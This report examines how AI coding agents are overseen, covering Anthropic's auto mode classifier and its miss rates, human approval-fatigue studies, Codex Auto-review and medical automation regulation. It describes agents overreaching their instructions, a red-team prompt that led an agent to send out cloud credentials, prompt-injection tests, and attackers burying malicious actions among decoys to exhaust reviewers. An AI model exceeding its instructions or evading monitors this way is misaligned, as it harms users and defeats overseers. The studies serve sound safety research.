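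The classifier compares each action with a list of things to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, sending it outside the organisation or switching off security logs. It then checks for exceptions and for evidence that the user asked for the action. A vague request doesn't count as evidence. If a user says "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop the agent from deleting branches (parallel versions of the code) on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as the branch the agent may overwrite.

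When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way. The user gets a notification and can approve the action so the agent can retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an automated run with no user to ask, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

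Claude Code handles a few drastic deletions, such as erasing the user's home folder, differently. In a terminal, it asks the user directly and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The agent can then continue with other work, whereas an ordinary prompt stops all work until the user returns.

### What the classifier misses

In March Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions:

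| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier less safe, but it blocks far fewer harmless actions. The first stage alone would block about one harmless action in 12, which might lead users to go back to skipping permissions. With both stages, the classifier blocks one in 250.

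The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because those cases came from real work, but it rests on only about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

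A test in February exposed a related weakness in checks based on what the user wants. An Anthropic researcher, playing an attacker, e-mailed a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine instructions with a request to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had typed the instruction, the checks had no conflict with the user's wishes to detect. Only limits on which files and servers the agent could reach would reliably have helped. By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside.

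Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to attacks Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic; the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

### What 1,053 testers caught

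Miss rates of 7% or 17% seem less high when compared with human review. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its March figures, and suggested that many were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because most commands are harmless and even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

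Users rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes how it will do a task before changing anything. They are clearly willing to reject some requests. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas the main reason to reject a command is that it looks wrong or dangerous. A plan is also easier to review because it comes once per task, in ordinary language, when it is still easy to change course.

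To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command did not run either way.

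The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. Adding human approval to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

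At these rates, a prompt is hard to justify for ordinary commands. In the earlier example, people caught half of the harmful actions, and an approval was worth its cost if the average loss exceeded $1,000. That threshold rises to about $3,700 if people catch 13.6%, and to $10,000 if they catch 5%.

Anthropic designed the comparison and benefits from the result, so independent experiments on approval are an important cross-check. The testers also had little to lose. People might look harder at a command that could delete their own work, though they might also be in more of a hurry. "Clearly dangerous" commands suit a classifier with a list of things to block. The study did not test the kind of knowledge a developer might have, such as that a database named "test2" is the live one.

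The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall gap. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If people who click quickly reach 50 prompts more often, part of the decline is due to differences between users rather than fatigue.

The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March makes it unlikely that overblocking explains the result. Even with these limitations, developers working on their own code would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

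### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026, starting with those its safety systems had flagged from users who had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

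These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm overall. The flagging could also favour auto mode. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which the classifier had stopped something dangerous, those sessions would end without harm and lower auto mode's percentage.

Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had warned them in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual group would have included more of the work that could cause serious harm. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is stronger evidence because the people and the classifier reviewed the same commands.

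Some customers seem to save their attention for risky work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call himself when working on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Zhou had previously started building his own version of auto mode, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. These are marketing stories about satisfied customers, but the habits they describe match Anthropic's advice, which is still to review high-stakes production changes personally.

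### From preview to default

On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a tutorial for beginners, reports that an update on 25 September extended this to every plan. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on Pro, Max and Team plans. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law and for automated runs that don't specify a mode.

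Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so users need to attend to it much less often. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but those users chose it and may have been more productive already.

### Codex and other agents

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox. By default it can read files, edit the project and run local commands without asking, and it requests approval for anything beyond that. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced an Auto-review option, which sends those requests to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same.

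Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to proceed after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. At 30 seconds a prompt, answering three prompts instead of 720 takes a person a minute and a half instead of six hours.

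The Codex reviewer receives more context than Anthropic's classifier, including the results of the agent's earlier calls. This helps it judge an action but also exposes it to any instructions an attacker has hidden there. The reviewer stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse some actions despite the user's approval.

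In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers managed to mislead it. They also say it would not stop a model deliberately hiding its aims, because it checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Codex's Auto-review with Claude's auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of attacks on Codex succeeded, compared with 19.03% when it had full access. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permissions bypassed, so nearly all of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves and the test provides little evidence about the classifier. OpenAI had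 released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Other agents draw the line in different places. Zhong and colleagues compared how six of them treat files when the agent uses the harness's own tools, and whether they confine shell commands:

| Agent | Edits inside the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with manual approval | Asks | Asks | Optional |
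| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, but may offer to rerun a command outside it |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but may offer to rerun a command outside it |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |

A refusal in the first two columns does not fully protect a file, because an agent that cannot open it with the harness's tools may be able to reach it with a shell command. This gap contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

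Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely see or control. Codex did have a clear setting for Auto-review, which was off by default. But when they selected "Needs approval" for an e-mail account connected to the Claude chatbot, Claude still created a draft without asking. It appeared to have used an automated reviewer, so a user who had chosen human approval could lose it without knowing. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool.

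Zhong and colleagues instead propose making more of the agent's actions reversible. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still held for the user to accept or reject. YoloFS cannot undo actions outside the file system, such as sending an e-mail or changing a remote database.

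### Did Anthropic remove a check?

Anthropic replaced the human check in the default settings with an automated one. Users can still choose the old prompt, which also returns after repeated blocks. Auto mode adds a check for users who had been skipping permissions. It probably also gives better protection to those who clicked through the prompts, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. Anthropic acknowledged in March that developers who read every command may get worse protection. They have to switch back to manual approval to avoid this.

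Besides catching some commands, the prompts kept users roughly aware of what the agent was doing. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning, after it had worked for seven hours with nobody watching. He could still reject bad code at that point, but it would have been too late to stop a leak.

Unlike human reviewers, who each miss different things, the classifier may also wrongly approve the same command for many users, which gives attackers a good reason to search for such a command.

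Users have continued to want fewer prompts even where hardly any remain. Claude Code used to show a prompt before deleting a user's home folder, even when permission checks were bypassed. A recent version lets users turn off that prompt too, with a setting Anthropic named "even more dangerously skip permissions".

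## Experiments on what people catch when asked to approve

Smaller experiments by other researchers in 2026 support Anthropic's finding that people approve much of what they should refuse. Fatigue explains only part of this, because many participants approved harmful or unwanted actions within their first dozen or so prompts.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, calendar work and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions served the user's requests, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those requests,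 such as trying to buy a $25 lounge pass and trying to read the user's private messages.

One group of 34 participants approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The remaining 35 set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

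| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when prompted about overreach | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on checks, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the automated reviewer is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

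The main problem was that participants used their rules to put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, but also 11 that the user's requests required. A "never" rule for private information would not have blocked anything the user's requests required. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it, and 17 of those 23 agreed when the assistant asked to read their private messages. Among the people asked to approve every action, only 12 of 34 agreed.

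Participants with standing rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than those asked to approve every action, yet they approved overreach more readily. The automated reviewer removed nearly half the prompts, and seven of the ten that remained concerned overreach, but participants were no better at refusing it. These results complicate the argument that people judge better when they get fewer prompts. An automated reviewer that sends a suspicious action to the user still depends on the user to refuse it.

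Yan's result doesn't refute approval fatigue. Eighteen prompts in less than two and a half minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so cutting the number to 11 would not have reduced fatigue much. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more prompts.

The 67% approval rate covers only actions for which participants had chosen "ask", so it excludes participants who had already ruled an action out. That exclusion cannot explain the whole gap, because when every overreaching action is counted, including those that "never" rules blocked, the share that ran was 60% under standing rules and 40% under per-action approval. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants assigned at random.

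The experiment can't show why the rules had this effect. People who wrote rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, or taken a prompt as a sign that the action complied with their rules. Participants felt in control under all three arrangements.

Some of the approvals were sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed and most travellers would not mind. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 32% with per-action approval and 61% with standing rules. No real money or messages were at stake, so participants may have been more relaxed than they would be in real use. The categories were also broad. A traveller who wants the airport ride but not the lounge pass can't express that in one rule about spending, and might commit more readily to a rule with a price limit.

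A working product would also have to sort each of the agent's tools into the right category. When Yan tested a language model on this task, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

### What the prompt leaves out

Yan's participants could see what each action would do, but whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an attentive user has no reason to refuse.

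Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four versions of the approval prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
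| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but with only 20 people per version the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. The summary did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps; participants approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

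The best prompt took twice as long as the simplest one, and participants who used it refused 14% of harmless requests instead of 8%. This would be a serious drawback in real work, where nearly every request is harmless. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a user who refused 14% of harmless actions would turn down about 140 of them to stop at most one harmful one. People would presumably become less suspicious if harmful requests were that rare, but then they would probably catch fewer of them.

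Hossain and colleagues also used the software behind the summary to block actions automatically when it detected a violation or lacked the evidence to judge. In simulated attacks on agents running two small language models, this cut harmful outcomes from 110 of 240 runs to 13, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 214 of 240 to 206. The software needs a complete record of what the agent has done. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%.

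### Checking finished work

An agent can also work without interruption and leave the user to check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

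In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, and 16 of 31 completed attempts ended in a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

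The full record of steps was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's process, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, though they took longer. Participants saw different tasks with each display, so the comparison is rough, and their explanations are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price there.

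The third study combined the list with the full record. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged answers with both the old and new interfaces. When they caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much in a study of this size.

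The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from no longer rejecting two correct ones. Participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

The check marks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. The participants also knew they were looking for errors and had about five minutes for each answer. People would probably check less carefully in everyday use, as several participants admitted.

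### Why people keep clicking "allow"

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and people may be less careful than they say.

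Some interviewees trusted their agent more after it had performed well, but others had run out of time or patience. One complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read any of the code. The study therefore warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or deadlines instead of a considered preference.

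Inattentive approvals are a problem for systems that learn from them. If a user clicks "allow" 50 times because they are in a hurry, the software may treat those clicks as permanent permission to run similar actions without a prompt. Developers could avoid this by asking users to confirm a proposed rule separately, when they are less busy.

An observer can't easily tell trust from fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. Among 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews, ordered by reviewer experience.

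Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. The drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, because reviewers often comment to request changes and would request fewer if the code were better. A convincing test would need to measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

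### When more prompts make a system less safe

If reviewers do tire, each unnecessary prompt makes them less likely to catch the next harmful action, an effect the earlier formula for time saved leaves out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this could make a system that asks more often less safe.

The simulation uses 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or a block. Software scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

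r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. After that, their reliability drops by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th and a floor of 20% at the 65th.

If this reviewer sees all 125 actions, their detection rate is at its floor for the last 60, and four in five dangerous actions in that stretch get through. Overall, 57% of dangerous actions get through. The best setting sends only 80 of the actions (64%) to the reviewer. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but the reviewer is more alert for the rest, and the overall share that gets through falls to 42%.

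The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure. The simulation used the formula above in place of a human reviewer, and language models played the three "reviewers" in a separate test of how far people agree about risk. The formula also never lets the reviewer recover, which might suit one long session but not 125 requests spread over a week. And it assumes the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Someone who misses most problems from the start has less accuracy to lose, so extra prompts might do less damage than the simulation suggests.

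It is still plausible that an extra prompt improves safety only if it is likely to catch more harm than it later causes the reviewer to miss.

An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 decoys. A system that sent 26% resisted until the attacker used about 100 decoys. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind has warned of attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

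### Plans, checkpoints and irreversible steps

These experiments suggest that cutting the number of approvals has limited value, because people miss a great deal even when they have seen only a few prompts. None of the experiments establishes an ideal number. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, better information reduced harmful approvals by more than half while the number of requests stayed at 12. The timing and subject of a prompt also matter.

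Approving a plan is a good way to settle what the user wants, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But a plan can't show mistakes the agent hasn't made yet, and some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers because the steps looked sensible. The same paper cites a 2025 study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, which found that involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Participants also changed their goals as they saw results, and a plan approved at the start could not have accounted for those changes.

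Checkpoints during a task can catch mistakes that reviewing a plan can't. *When Should Users Check?* gives a method for placing them. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets ten steps in a row right is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). When a checkpoint reveals a mistake, the user has to look back through the steps since the last checkpoint, and the agent has to redo everything from the first error onwards. The method chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time, including the time the user spends on confirmations. It therefore places checkpoints more often where the agent is less reliable.

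In the experiment described earlier, which had 48 participants, these checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229. They saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it made it midway, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. The simulated agents were right on 87.5% to 93% of steps, so a more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints. The experiment measured time, and the agent could redo every step it got wrong. When an action can't be undone, such as e-mailing a confidential file, the checkpoint has to come before it.

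Irreversible steps therefore seem the natural place for a prompt. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 77% of practitioners said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But in Yan's experiment, 35% of the people who had to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch, as did 59% of those whose standing rule was to ask. None of these studies tested whether people would refuse more often if they had to approve only irreversible steps.

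An automatic block is safer than a prompt when the user would never want the action, as it was for Citigroup's trader. Prompts are more useful when the right answer depends on something only the user knows, such as whether a colleague still needs the file. Even then, the user needs to see what the agent is about to do and how it relates to the original request.

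## Medicine: a supervised sedation machine, exempt advice and a prescription pilot

In medicine, regulators often decide how much a machine may do without a person, and sometimes state in advance what evidence would let it do more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a sedation machine on condition that an anaesthetist was on site, and specified two studies that could lead it to lift the condition. Congress exempted some medical software from FDA rules provided that the software only gives advice. Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions under a plan that reduces doctors' review in stages.

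### How Sedasys controlled the dose

Patients often need sedation for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, or for a similar examination of the stomach. In the United States, either a nurse gives a sedative and an opioid under the examining doctor's direction, or an anaesthetist gives propofol. Propofol wears off quickly but can stop a patient's breathing, and its label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Johnson & Johnson developed the Sedasys machine so that the examining doctor and a nurse could give propofol without an anaesthetist.

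FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how the machine worked. The team entered a dose rate. Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It tracked the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It tested whether the patient was still responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze.

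If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the propofol and resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If the patient stopped breathing or oxygen fell much further, it stopped the drug until a person restarted it. If blood pressure was low, it sounded an alarm but kept giving the drug, because propofol might not be the cause. Staff could raise the dose rate only once every three minutes, and by an amount that depended on how responsive the patient was.

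These automatic limits did not fully cover the small extra doses that staff could give by pressing a button. Staff gave at least one in 77% of colonoscopies in the main trial. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between extra doses, but if the patient had stopped breathing, it only displayed a warning. Like the trader at Citigroup, a nurse could dismiss the warning and continue.

The company ran that trial in 2007 with 1,000 patients at eight centres, comparing Sedasys with the usual sedation given by a nurse. The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. With Sedasys, the average was 82% lower in colonoscopies and 36% lower in stomach examinations, though the second difference could be due to chance. Colonoscopy patients recovered from sedation in about three minutes instead of six, and no patient was admitted to hospital because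 of Sedasys.

However, 12 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five (1.0%) in the other group. With so few cases, this difference could also be chance, but deep sedation is the problem anaesthetists are trained to manage. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist, so it was weak evidence that the machine could replace one.

### An anaesthetist on site

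In 2009 an advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. The FDA refused anyway, and Johnson & Johnson appealed, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA doubted that the proposed training would prepare staff to rescue an over-sedated patient, because no clinical study had tested it.

When the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, it required two human checks. A trained member of the team had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, and could take no part in the examination. An anaesthetist also had to be on site and immediately available. The FDA expected Johnson & Johnson to put the second requirement into its contracts with hospitals and clinics. The company said in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System* that it would offer the machine only to places that met this requirement,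 starting with a limited launch in 2014.

Whether the second check required extra staff depended on the facility. A hospital with operating theatres already has anaesthetists on site, and one of them could be on call for several rooms using Sedasys. A clinic with a single examination room would have to bring in an anaesthetist to wait, and that person could give the propofol instead. The machine would save such a clinic no specialist labour, however well it worked.

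Clinical limits also reduced the saving. The FDA approved Sedasys only for light to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or mildly ill. A centre that also treated sicker patients might still need an anaesthetist for them. So the staffing condition was the bigger obstacle for small clinics, while the clinical limits probably mattered more in hospitals.

### Two studies that could lift the condition

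The FDA required the company to run two further studies, and set out which results would rule out removing the on-site anaesthetist.

The first study would follow 866 patients and record how staff responded to the machine's oxygen alarms. The FDA expected a response to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the anaesthetist on site. Even if staff had a 99% chance of responding to each alarm, they would have only a 37% chance of responding to all of them in a study that recorded 100.

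The second study would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthetist had to rescue one. The study would fail if there were two rescues, or one caused by a defect in the training. The number of patients follows from the FDA's aim of being 99% confident that the true rescue rate was no higher than one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, 7,430 patients would need about 7.4 rescues on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 0.5%, so passing would be strong evidence of safety.

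Even a fairly safe machine could still fail the study. If the true rate were one rescue in 5,000 patients, five times better than the FDA's threshold, the chance of two or more rescues during the study would be about 44%. The FDA preferred the risk of keeping an unnecessary anaesthetist to the risk of removing one who was needed.

Collecting the evidence was also slow. Beudamed's *P080009 S002* and *P080009 S003*, which reproduce FDA records, show that the agency approved study protocols in October and November 2014, about a year and a half after it approved the machine. All the patients had to come from places with an anaesthetist on site, and those places had the least need for Sedasys. A company in this position has to find enough customers while the restriction is in force to gather the evidence for removing it.

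### Software that only advises

Johnson & Johnson applied for approval in March 2008 and waited more than five years. A company whose software only advises doctors may not have to apply at all. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the training organisation CITI Program describe the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

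- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to them.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

According to DocNotes' blog post *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), drug interaction checks and lists of possible diagnoses can qualify for the exemption, but software that detects a stroke or a dangerous infection from live data cannot.

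The FDA had been wary of exempting software that gives a doctor one recommendation instead of several options, but it relaxed its interpretation in guidance issued on 6 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency will now choose not to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software* (Chen, 2026) reports that a revised version replaced this guidance on 29 January. A doctor who receives a single recommendation can accept it without having to choose from a list, which is closer to clicking through an approval prompt.

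The exemption gives companies a good reason to design a product as advice. Suppose two companies build the same software for adjusting the dose of a drug, except that one version shows a doctor the new dose and the reasons for it, while the other changes the dose automatically. The first company may be able to sell its product without FDA review, but the second may need years of trials. The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* advises investors and companies that software is likely to avoid regulation as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, "offers options rather than commands" and explains its reasoning clearly.

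The software has to meet the criteria, however it is labeled. But Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that intended use and marketing also affect regulatory risk, so a company has to be careful how it describes its product.

Users of coding agents wanted fewer approvals, but this law rewards a company for requiring a doctor's approval. Liability rules can similarly give a carmaker a reason to keep the driver responsible. The company gets the same reward whether doctors study each recommendation or accept them all.

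There is a good patient-safety case for the exemption. A doctor can examine the patient and may know something that the records omit. The criteria also exclude cases in which a doctor's review would be least reliable. A doctor has no time to check the reasoning behind an urgent alarm and would find it hard to verify how software interpreted a scan. Requiring the software to show the basis for its advice should also help. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information cut approvals of harmful requests by more than half.

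Even with the best information, participants approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. DocNotes calls the principle sound but cautions that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, is real. Since the FDA does not regulate exempt software as a device, a company doesn't have to show the agency that doctors catch the software's mistakes.

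### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Doctronic, a health technology company, has built an AI system that does more than give advice. It deals directly with patients and will send prescriptions to pharmacies itself once doctors stop reviewing each case first. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not allow this, but that Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

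The pilot began in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a treatment plan.

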